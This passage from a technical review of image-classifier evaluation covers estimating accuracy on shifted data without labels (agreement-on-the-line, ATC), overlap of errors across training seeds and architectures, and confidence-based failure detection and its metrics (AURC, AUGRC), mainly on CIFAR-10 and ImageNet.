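They argue that a network can memorise a wrong label only by relying on details unrelated to the class. Each detail has little effect on the original images, but a shift that changes many of them at once can change the network's answer. In their linear simulations with some wrong labels, more training data raised the original accuracy and lowered the shifted accuracy. CIFAR-10 has far fewer wrong labels than the satellite experiment, so the linear relation between its original and shifted accuracy probably still holds. The result matters more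 for large image collections with labels from the web.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found further problems outside image classification:

- **Tabular data:** *Data Curation Matters* (2025) applies the linear fit to tables of data and warns that training on uncurated text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text) can lead to spurious predictions of shifted performance. It connects the problem to model collapse. A model that gives the same answer for every input scores exactly the share of that answer in each test set, so several such models could form a neat line without having learned the task.
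- **Data from several sources:** *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) looks at provenance shift, where the connection between a data source and the labels changes. Over five training runs, the accuracy on the worst-off group in the original data was not strongly correlated with the same measure on shifted data. Five runs of one model are too few to rule out a trend across many models, but they show that the original score may not help in choosing between runs.

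In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, the strength of the shift predicted accuracy on shifted data better than the original score did. Testers can therefore measure a model at several known strengths and fit a line to the results.

### Estimating shifted accuracy without labels

Drawing an accuracy line requires labels for the new images. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a method by Baek and colleagues that avoids this requirement, and adapts it to large pretrained models. The method uses agreement, the share of images for which two networks give the same answer, right or wrong. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, agreement on the new images plotted against agreement on the original images also falls on a line, which is nearly the same as the line for accuracy.

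The estimate takes four steps:

1. Collect several networks and measure their accuracy on labelled original images.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the original images and on the unlabelled new images.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
4. Put each network's original accuracy into that line to get an estimate of its accuracy on the new images.

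A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often the particular networks agree on the new images. If networks h and h′ lie on the shared line, then

average of Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) for h and h′ = Φ⁻¹(new agreement) + a × [average of Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(original agreement)]

Each pair of networks gives one such equation, so three or more networks give enough equations to solve for each network's accuracy on the new images. The networks can be snapshots of a single model. With snapshots of one ResNet-18 taken every five passes through the training data, the average error in the estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 was 2.2 points.

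*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method that needs only one network. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of original held-out images below it equals the network's failure rate on those images. The estimated failure rate on the new images is the share of them below the same threshold. For example, if a network fails on 5% of the original images, the threshold is set so that 5% of them fall below it. If 12% of the new images fall below it, the estimated failure rate is 12%. Using a score based on all the class probabilities instead of the highest one often gave better results.

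Baek and colleagues compared these methods with two simpler ones. One estimates a network's accuracy as its average confidence, and the other estimates the average accuracy of two networks as the rate at which they agree. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

| Shifted set | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
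| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 | 5.42 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 4.47 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 1.32 | 1.31 | 5.94 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10-C, colour saturation | 0.41 | 0.69 | 2.03 | 4.14 |

ALine-D and ATC perform almost equally well here, although ATC is less accurate for weak networks. An error of 1.1 points is about what one would expect from labelling 470 randomly chosen images and testing a network with 90% accuracy on them. On CIFAR-10.2, however, labelling about 50 images would do as well as ALine-D.

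The CIFAR-10.2 error arises because the accuracy and agreement lines differ. At WRN-28-10's original score of 95.9%, the accuracy line gives 85.3% and the agreement line gives 89.1%. Wrong labels may partly explain this, since *Deephys* found many in CIFAR-10.2. If two networks both recognise a mislabelled cat, they agree with each other but are both marked wrong.

Garg and colleagues reported larger errors for ATC in their own tests, which used a DenseNet, a convolutional network with many extra connections between layers. ATC's average error was 2.9 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.9 points on corrupted images, compared with 6.9 and 11.9 points for average confidence. They also trained a simple network on MNIST and estimated its accuracy on three other digit sets, including SVHN. ATC's average error there was 2.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the score it used, while estimates based on agreement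 between two networks were off by 24.4 points.

They also proved that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled images can work for every shift. Suppose half of the blurry pictures in the original data are cats and half are dogs, and the new, unlabelled pictures include more that look like cats. There may be more cats now, in which case most of the blurry pictures are probably cats too. Or people may have taken more clear pictures of cats, and the blurry ones are still evenly split. The unlabelled pictures can look the same in both cases, but a classifier that calls every blurry picture a cat is more accurate in the first case. Any estimate therefore depends on an assumption about what has changed.

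This matters when a class contains new kinds of object. In tests with 17 ImageNet classes of living things, ATC's average error was 4.2 points when the new images showed the same kinds of animal as the training images and 11.4 points when they showed different kinds. STL-10 could pose a similar problem for CIFAR-10 networks, because the most common airplane keyword in CIFAR-10 was "stealth bomber".

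Testers can check without labels whether the agreements lie on a line, and if they don't, the agreement method's estimates may be unreliable. On the Camelyon17 tissue images the agreements did not lie on a line, and ALine-D was off by 5.5 points. Passing this check does not guarantee an accurate estimate. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither the accuracy line nor the agreement line holds under every shift, and describes an experiment in which researchers re-split data by the amount of blue so that agreement no longer tracked accuracy. Networks that rely on the same misleading cue can agree on wrong answers. The agreement method is also specific to neural networks, since the agreement line differs from the accuracy line for random forests and most other older methods.

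Researchers are still refining these estimates. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls ATC a heuristic that works well and proposes a separate threshold for each predicted class. *ALSA* (2025) estimates accuracy on shifted data from raw class scores instead of class probabilities. *ODP-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing such methods.

### How many images fail, but not which

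All of these methods estimate how many images a model will misclassify. For WRN-28-10, the line of Baek and colleagues gives a failure rate of 10.6% on the balanced version of CIFAR-10.1, or about 212 of its 2,000 images. The network actually failed on about 198. The line does not identify those images or show which classes most of them belong to, and it gives the same number for every model with the same original score. The trend also depends on which images are in the set, and it can reverse on a specially chosen set such as CIFAR-10-NEG.

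ATC's threshold divides the images into two groups, but its estimate is correct whenever the number of images below the threshold equals the number of failures, even if they are not the same images. If 198 images fall below the threshold and the network classified 80 of them correctly, the estimate is still exact as long as exactly 80 failures lie above it.

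## Do two models with the same accuracy fail on the same images?

Two models that each classify 95 of the same 100 images correctly may fail on the same five images, on some of the same images, or on entirely different ones.

| Failures in common | Images both get right | Images only one gets wrong | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 93 | 4 | 96% |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

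The last column is the share of images that both models get right or both get wrong. In the first pair, replacing one model with the other doesn't change which images are misclassified. In the last pair, it fixes every old failure but introduces five new ones, so test accuracy stays at 95%.

If the two models failed independently, they would share 0.05 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.25 failures on average. Real networks are close to the middle row. Two CIFAR-10 ResNets that differ only in their random seed share about 60% of their failures, and so do networks of different designs.

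### Retraining the same network

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 a hundred times. The runs differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images, the random crops and flips, and small rounding effects in the graphics card's software. Accuracy was about 90.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points, but on average two of these networks gave different answers on 10.7% of the test images. Pairs of 6-layer ResNets disagreed on 20.1% of the images, and pairs of ResNet-18s on 4.8%.

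A tiny change to one weight is enough to make two networks classify some images differently. Summers and Dinneen changed one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows and kept everything else the same. After three passes through the training data, one network with such a change had an accuracy of 41.3%, while the unaltered network had 30.9%. Both ended near 90%, but networks that differed by one such change gave different predictions for 10.6% of the images, almost as many as networks with different seeds.

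A half-point difference in accuracy can come from the random seed alone. Picard's *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a 9-layer ResNet with 500 seeds and found scores around 90.5% as often as scores around 91.0%.

In the largest experiment of this kind, Jordan (2023) trained a 9-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 (*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*). The average accuracy was 94.42%, so an average run misclassified 558 test images. With this many runs, it is possible to measure how often each image is misclassified. Image 776 was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and image 796 in 60.7%.

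Once these rates are known, a run's errors on different images are nearly independent. If they were exactly independent, both images would be right in 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. More generally, if εᵢ is the share of runs that fail on image i, independence implies that

standard deviation of the number of failures = √(Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ))

For the 10,000 test images this gives 14.5 failures, and Jordan observed 14.9.

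We can calculate the overlap between two runs' failures from the same numbers. Squaring 14.5 gives Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) = 210. Two separate runs both fail on image i with probability εᵢ², so on average they share Σ εᵢ² = 558 − 210 = 348 failures, or 62% of each run's total. The other 210 failures in each run depend on the seed. If every image were equally hard, the two runs would share only 31 failures.

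The random seed changes which images a network gets wrong but hardly changes how many it gets wrong in the long run. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the best quarter of the runs by their score on the first half. On the second half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average. With unlimited CIFAR-10 test images, a fully trained network's accuracy would vary between seeds with a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points.

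Jordan also gives a proof, following a 2021 result by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, that the rate at which two runs disagree should equal their error rate. The proof assumes that the runs' votes are calibrated, so if 70% of runs call each of a set of images "cat", 70% of those images really are cats. If the other 30% of runs answer "dog" and the other 30% of images are dogs, one run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and two runs disagree with the same probability. The 14-layer ResNets came close to the predicted equality, with an error rate of 10.0% and disagreement on 10.7% of images. This is one reason agreement between networks can be used to estimate accuracy without labels.

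Averaging the predictions of several networks can correct failures that depend on the seed, but it cannot help much with an image that nearly every run gets wrong. In Summers and Dinneen's tests, averaging the predictions of two 14-layer ResNets raised accuracy by 1.8 points.

Which training images a model forgets is also partly random and partly consistent between runs. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) measured how readily fine-tuned classifiers forget individual training images. Between seeds, with the training set held fixed, these measurements had correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 in four settings. An earlier version of the paper found almost no correlation, but only because it matched images by their position in lists that were in different orders. Comparing failures between runs requires matching the images first.

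### Different designs, similar errors

Two accurate models have the same outcome on most images simply because both are usually right. Error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed same outcome − same outcome expected by chance) / (1 − same outcome expected by chance)

Two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on a share a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of the images. Error consistency is 1 if the models fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their failures overlap as much as expected by chance.

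*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 published ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to recent designs, and 20 CIFAR-10 networks picked at random from those an automatic search had tried. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) recomputed the predictions of 1,000 copies of one small, weak CIFAR-10 network. The table compares these with Jordan's runs, including 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. Error consistency is calculated here from each study's figures, except for the small network, where it equals the correlation between runs reported by Knopov and Shvai.

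| Networks | Test set | Average accuracy | Same outcome | Expected by chance | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-9, different seeds (Jordan) | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 95.8% | 89.5% | 0.60 |
| One small network, different seeds (Knopov and Shvai) | CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 78.5% | 50.0% | 0.57 |
| 20 designs from a search (Mania and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 97.5% | 93.8% | 0.60 |
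| One ResNet-18, different seeds (Jordan) | ImageNet | 71.0% | 87.2% | 58.8% | 0.69 |
| 66 published networks (Mania and colleagues) | ImageNet | 75.6% | 85% | 62% | 0.61 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a network's design seems to change which images it misclassifies about as much as changing the random seed does. On ImageNet, the errors of copies of one network overlap somewhat more than the errors of different networks do. Part of that gap arises because the 66 different networks vary in accuracy, and a less accurate network must misclassify some images that a more accurate one gets right.

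Of the images, 27.8% were classified correctly by all 66 ImageNet networks, and 4.7% were misclassified by all of them. Mania and colleagues see such similarity as one reason reusing the test sets did little damage.

How a network is trained can matter more than its design. Jordan weakened CIFAR-10 training by removing either 80% of the training images or the random crops and other image alterations. Both changes lowered average accuracy to 87.5%, but the networks trained without alterations had 3.5 times the variance between runs. Combining many of them raised accuracy to 91.2%, while combining the networks trained on less data raised it only to 89.8%. The networks trained without alterations therefore had more failures that depended on the seed, even though single networks from both groups were equally accurate on average.

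### One image at a time

The comparisons so far are mostly between models of similar accuracy. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) tested on ImageNet whether a more accurate model correctly classifies every image that a weaker one does, by measuring how often the weaker model is right where the stronger one is wrong. The larger the gap in accuracy, the less often this happened.

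Some images don't follow this pattern. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) looked for them in *Deconstructing Distributions* using accuracy profiles. An image's accuracy profile plots the probability that a model classifies it correctly against the model's accuracy on the whole test set. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks 50 times each on random subsets of 10,000 images and tested every network twice in each pass through its training data. Testing the networks throughout training gave the profiles points at both low and high accuracy.

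They sort images by the shape of the profile:

- **Easy:** even weak models are right, so the profile stays near 1.
- **Hard:** even the best models are wrong, so it stays near 0.
- **Compatible:** the probability of a correct answer rises in step with overall accuracy, so a model with 70% accuracy is right about 70% of the time.
- **Non-monotone:** over some range, models with higher overall accuracy do worse on the image.

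An image counts as non-monotone if the falls in its profile add up to more than 0.1. For example, if the probability of a correct answer rises to 0.7, falls to 0.4 and then rises to 0.9, the total fall is 0.3, so the image is non-monotone. Each remaining image goes to whichever of the other three shapes is closest to its profile.

A better model can do worse on some images. For example, weak ImageNet models misclassify a picture of corn cobs as a honeycomb, which the corn resembles at low resolution. Somewhat better models rule out honeycomb but do not yet confidently predict corn. In another picture, labeled "Dalmatian", stronger models detect a football beside the dog and no longer predict "Dalmatian".

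Kaplun and colleagues found that a significant fraction of the images in standard datasets are non-monotone and that the mix of types depends little on the architecture. Pretraining has a much larger effect. For networks pretrained on a 32-by-32-pixel version of ImageNet, far fewer CIFAR-10 images were non-monotone, and most were compatible. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch had profiles closer to those of a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch than to those of a pretrained ResNet-18 with the same overall accuracy.

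These images are also evidence against a simple explanation of the linear trend between original and shifted accuracy. In a model that Recht and colleagues proposed in 2019, every image has a difficulty d, every classifier has a skill s, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − d). A more skilled classifier is then more likely to be right on every image, and all classifiers rank the images in the same order of difficulty. Neither can be strictly true if better classifiers do worse on some images.

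### CIFAR-10-NEG

If enough images behave this way, a test set made of them should reverse the usual trend. Kaplun and colleagues built one from the test images of CINIC-10:

1. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on CIFAR-10 and kept only the images that it classified correctly, to remove wrong and ambiguous labels.
2. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and gave each remaining image a score for how much its profile falls.
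3. They took the 100 images with the highest scores in each class, 1,000 in all.

As the accuracy of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, their accuracy on CIFAR-10-NEG falls by about 20 points. The drop also appears for DenseNet-121, which was not used to choose the images, so it is not specific to ResNet-18. Pretrained networks improve on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-NEG together.

The set is a deliberate selection of extreme cases, so the drop of 20 points doesn't measure how common such images are. The accuracies of 60% to 80% are also well below the 93% to 96% of a fully trained ResNet. Part of the contrast with pretrained models comes from how the set was built, since it excludes the fine-tuned CLIP model's mistakes and that model therefore scores 100% on it.

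The result still matters for someone replacing an old classifier with a better one. The new classifier may fail on images that the old one classified correctly, even if its average accuracy is higher, and only an image-by-image comparison will reveal those failures.

### Equal test scores, unequal scores on shifted images

Networks with the same accuracy on the original test data may also differ in how many shifted images they misclassify. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these models over another, so chance determines which one it produces.

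They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a scaled-up ResNet pretrained on a much larger image collection, JFT-300M. They then tested both groups on ImageNet images with corruptions at the highest severity, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

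| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On heavily pixelated images, the accuracy of the ResNet-50s varied more than 20 times as much as on the original images. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of the 50 networks would typically be about ten points apart. Choosing the network with the highest ImageNet score would not have helped, because D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between accuracy on the original images and accuracy under any of the corruptions.

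The variation on ObjectNet is much smaller, only about twice that on the original images, but it is still more than chance differences between individual images would produce. A test that shuffled the errors between networks gave a p-value of 0.002 on ObjectNet and 0.203 on ImageNet. Pairs of ResNet-50s disagreed on 50.9% of the ObjectNet images and 24.5% of the ImageNet images from the same classes. Much of the disagreement on ObjectNet may be between two wrong answers, since each network gets about three quarters of the images wrong.

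Jordan found the same pattern in 1,000 ResNet-18s, using a method that removes the noise due to the size of the test set. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across the models was 0.03 points on ImageNet, 0.07 on its replication, ImageNet-V2, 0.18 on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, and 0.26 on a set of sketches. A seed that did well on one shifted set was rarely any better on another. The strongest correlation was between ImageNet-R and the sketches, with an R² of 0.14, probably because both contain many drawings.

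These results don't contradict the linear trend, which holds across models whose accuracies range widely. Copies of one network have almost identical true accuracies on the original data, so the trend can't explain whatever differences remain between them on shifted images.

### What to expect from CIFAR-10 networks

The experiments on shifted images used ImageNet, so what they imply for CIFAR-10 ResNets is an inference. On CIFAR-10.1, which resembles the original test set as ImageNet-V2 does, copies of one network are probably about equally good in truth. Their measured scores will still differ because the set is small. If errors overlap on CIFAR-10.1 as they do on CIFAR-10, with an error consistency κ of 0.6, the standard deviation between seeds for a failure rate p on n images is

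√((1 − κ) × p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.4 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 2,021) = 0.5 points

for a network that fails on 15% of them. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the 0.3-point lead of ResNet-110 over ResNet-32 on that set means very little.

Corruptions such as noise and strong blur should produce real differences between seeds, as they did on ImageNet, but the size of those differences is uncertain. The ResNet-50s were tested only at the highest severity, where most had lost the great majority of their accuracy, and CIFAR-10 images are much smaller. Anyone who reports CIFAR-10-C results from one trained network should at least train a few more and report the spread.

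How many more runs are needed depends on how much accuracy varies between runs. Knopov and Shvai calculated the number needed to show that two training methods are equally accurate, which is harder than failing to find a difference. The test requires choosing a margin in advance. If the margin is one percentage point, for example, the methods count as equivalent when the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their average accuracy lies entirely between −1 and +1 percentage points.

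The small network tested had a standard deviation of 1.36 points between seeds, and its worst run was 8 points below the median. An 80% chance of showing equivalence within one point would require 33 runs per method. Adam and SGD differed by only 0.02 points over ten matched seeds and passed the equivalence test. With just two of those seeds, the test would have shown equivalence only 4% of the time.

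The required number of runs grows roughly with the square of the standard deviation. A ResNet on the original CIFAR-10 test set, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, needs about five runs. The ResNet-50s on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, would need about a hundred per method. Some properties vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds in certified robustness, the share of images for which one can prove that no small change to the pixels will alter the answer. Even a successful equivalence test covers only average accuracy. The small network classified 4% of the test images correctly in all of its 1,000 runs.

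### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Wrong labels cause some of the failures that models share, but they can explain only a small part of the overlap on CIFAR-10. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* found that 0.54% of the test labels are wrong, which is 54 images. If all of Jordan's networks failed on all 54, these images would make up about a tenth of each run's 558 failures. Without them, two runs would still share 294 of 504 failures, or 58% instead of 62%.

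Wrong labels could cause up to 17% of failures by the 96.8%-accurate networks that Mania and colleagues compared, and up to about half of failures by a 99%-accurate network. The difference in failures between two such networks can be smaller than the number of wrong labels, so the one that scores higher may only have matched more of the wrong labels.

Ambiguous images are a separate problem, because people disagree about the right answer. A single label cannot show this disagreement, but CIFAR-10H records how many people chose each class for every CIFAR-10 test image. A tester can use these counts to sort a network's failures. If nearly everyone chose the official label, the network is wrong. If most people chose another class, the label is probably wrong. If the votes are split, neither the label nor the network's answer is clearly right, and whether to count the image as a failure is a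 matter of convention.

As a rough guide, Berkeley students in a small test matched the official label on about 385 of the 500 hardest original images. The other 115 or so include wrong labels, ambiguous pictures and the students' own mistakes.

Without human judgements, retraining the model several times is an easy first check on why it misclassifies an image. An image that some runs get right, like Jordan's image 776, can be learned from the existing training data, so its failures are at least partly due to chance. An image that every run gets wrong is a better candidate for relabelling, as Guo's ImageNet results suggest.

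Class probabilities can also help explain why an image is hard. Kaplun and colleagues note that some hard images are ambiguous or mislabelled, while on others even accurate models spread their probability over many classes. In the second case, the networks have not recognised the object. When good networks all put high probability on the same class, and it differs from the label, a person should check the label first, although the networks may also share a confident mistake.

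## Does a model's own confidence show which images it will get wrong?

On ordinary test images, a model's confidence largely shows which ones it will get wrong. A ResNet-18 with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 made 60% of its errors on the 10% of test images where its confidence was lowest. On corrupted images, confidence separates errors from correct predictions less well, and it is much higher than the actual chance that a prediction is right. Even on the original test set, models make some errors with high confidence, and anyone who checks the least confident images first will reach those last.

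### Why failures should have low confidence

A classifier in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each class. Near the border between two regions, the two highest class probabilities are almost equal, so confidence is low, and a small change to the image can change the predicted class. Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* that most mistakes happen where classes overlap or lie close together, and that testers should therefore look there first.

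Plain confidence was among the best of several methods tested for predicting which images a well-trained classifier would misclassify. It clearly beat surprise adequacy, an earlier score that measures how much the network's internal signals for an image differ from those for its training images. However, the uncertainty scores correlated only moderately with misclassification on real images, at about 0.4.

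DeepGini is a similar score for test selection, which means choosing the unlabelled images to label first. If the classifier gives the C classes the probabilities p₁ to p_C, then

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²)

A model's uncertainty about an image can be scored as the chance that two labels drawn at random from its predicted class probabilities would differ. The score is 0 when one class has all the probability. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of 0.9 when all are equally likely. Testers start with the images that have the highest scores.

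| Class probabilities | Sum of squares | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.9409 + 0.0004 + 0.0001 = 0.9414 | 0.06 |

An image with the probabilities in the bottom row goes near the end of the queue whether the prediction is right or wrong. If it is wrong, a tester with a small labelling budget (the number of images that can be labelled) will miss the mistake. A mistake made with high confidence is called a remote failure, and one made with low confidence is called a near-boundary failure. DeepGini can only be good at finding near-boundary failures.

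DeepGini and confidence can rank images differently. An image with class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gets a DeepGini score of 0.50, and one with 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 gets 0.60, so DeepGini ranks the second image as more suspicious even though its confidence is higher. Such differences probably matter little for an accurate ten-class network, which usually concentrates its probability on one or two classes.

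### How many failures low confidence finds

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and sorted the 10,000 test images by confidence. The network misclassified 708 of them, and 133 of these errors were cats mistaken for dogs or dogs for cats.

| Images kept, most confident first | Failures among them | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% |
| 7,000 | 43 | 0.61% |
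| 8,000 | 98 | 1.23% |
| 9,000 | 283 | 3.14% |
| 10,000 | 708 | 7.08% |

The 1,000 images the network was least confident about include 425 failures, about six times as many as a random 1,000 would. But the network classified the other 575 correctly, and labelling all 1,000 would leave 283 failures undiscovered.

Some of the eight failures in the most confident half may be labeling errors. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found that the CIFAR-10 test images that two classifiers got wrong with the highest confidence were very ambiguous or had incorrect labels.

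Gogulapati also tried to improve on confidence by measuring how far an image's internal features lie from the average for its predicted class. Ranking images by this distance alone left 48 failures in the most trusted half. Combining distance, confidence and entropy (a measure of how spread out the class probabilities are) left 34. Entropy alone left eight and put the images in almost exactly the same order as confidence. The study used one training run and a simple distance measure, so a better one might still help.

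A system can use such a ranking to accept the confident predictions and pass the rest to a person, which researchers call selective classification. A few labelled images can help someone choose a safe threshold. Gogulapati wanted a failure rate of at most 5% among accepted predictions. With 1,000 labelled images, the loosest entropy threshold that met this target accepted 846, including 15 failures (1.8%). The upper bound on the failure rate was 4.0%, after allowing for chance and for the comparison of 315 rules. On the test set, this threshold accepted 85% of the images, with a failure rate of 2.05%.

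With only 250 labelled images, the system could accept just 71% of the test images. The guarantee also assumes that future images come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it does not cover a set like CIFAR-10.1.

### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on average, so that it gets 80% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 right. It ranks well if its failures have lower confidence than its correct predictions. Each property has its own measure:

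- **Expected calibration error** sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. Zero is best.
- **AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random confidence values give 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

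A classifier can have either property without the other. Suppose classifiers A and B each get 80 of 100 images right.

| Classifier | Confidence on the 80 correct images | Confidence on the 20 failures | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 points | 50% |
| B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 19.8 points | 100% |

Classifier A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help find the 20 failures. With classifier B, rejecting every prediction below 0.97 removes all the failures and keeps all the correct answers. However, B's predictions at 0.95 confidence are all wrong, so 0.95 cannot be read as a 95% chance of being right. B's calibration error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.198 if the two confidence values fall into separate bins.

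Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that if confidence scores are only used to filter out failures, they need to rank correct predictions above wrong ones but don't need to be calibrated, since a small labelled set is enough to choose the threshold. Calibration matters when people interpret the scores themselves or use average confidence to estimate accuracy.

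In Gogulapati's results, combining confidence with entropy gave an AUROC of 92.4%, and adding the distance lowered it to 88.1%. The scores with distance were slightly better calibrated as estimates of the chance of failure, with an error of 1.9 points instead of 2.6. That improvement is small enough to be chance, but the drop in AUROC is far too large.

### Purpose-built methods against plain confidence

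Researchers have proposed many replacements for plain softmax confidence. Jaeger and colleagues found that research groups were testing them in different ways, often on only one kind of failure, and built a common benchmark. It has six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Camelyon17 tissue images, ImageNet objects grouped into broad categories, and iWildCam wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.

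The tests include the original images, the 15 standard corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and unfamiliar examples of known classes, such as tissue from a new hospital. They also include images of new classes, such as SVHN digits, CIFAR-100 objects and small ImageNet pictures for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Four of the methods compared with plain confidence were:

- **Dropout** switches off random parts of the network, runs the image through it 50 times and averages the class probabilities.
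- **ConfidNet** adds a second network, which learns to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.
- **Deep Gamblers** trains the classifier with an extra option to hold back its answer.
- **DeVries and Taylor's method** trains the classifier to output a separate confidence value.

The main measure was AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. It is the average of the failure rates for the most confident image, the two most confident images, and so on up to the full set. A low AURC can therefore come from a good ranking or from an accurate classifier. The table gives AURC in percent. For dropout, the score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

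| Method | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with SVHN digits | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.56 | 9.3 | 42.9 | 6.2 |
| Dropout | 0.54 | 8.1 | 43.4 | 5.4 |
| ConfidNet | 0.53 | 8.9 | 42.7 | 14.3 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.54 | 8.9 | 42.2 | 10.1 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 0.52 | 9.8 | 42.0 | 9.6 |

The three methods that add special training were slightly better than plain confidence on CIFAR-10 but much worse on iWildCam. Across the whole benchmark, none of the published methods consistently beat the softmax baselines, which included confidence averaged over dropout runs. Dropout did better on corrupted images almost entirely because it was more accurate (75.0% against 72.8%), since its AUROC was practically the same as plain confidence's. The CIFAR-10 classifier was VGG-13, a convolutional network without skip connections, so the figures may differ for a ResNet.

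Rounding can spoil the comparison, because softmax often produces a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, and all images with that value tie. With the usual 32-bit numbers, rounding affected 82% of a vision transformer's CIFAR-10 predictions and cut its AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%. Using 64-bit numbers fixed this. The VGG-13 was hardly affected at 32 bits but lost almost two points at 16 bits.

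### The revised measure

Two years later, Traub and colleagues, who included three of the benchmark's four authors, showed that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident failures. In a test set of 9,000 images, the size of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 set, a failure on the model's most confident prediction counts in every accepted group, and it makes the failure rate 100% in the group of one image. It adds (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9,000) / 9,000 to the average, or 0.11 percentage points. A failure halfway down the confidence ranking adds a fourteenth as much.

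The methods in the table's CIFAR-10 column differ by less than 0.11 points, so a single mislabelled image at the top of the ranking could reverse their order. Traub and colleagues found a similar case on CIFAR-10, where Deep Gamblers was more accurate than dropout and ranked its failures better, but had a worse AURC because a few of its 446 failures were very confident.

Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted failures by the number of all images instead of the number accepted. A failure in first place then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. The result depends on two quantities:

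AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

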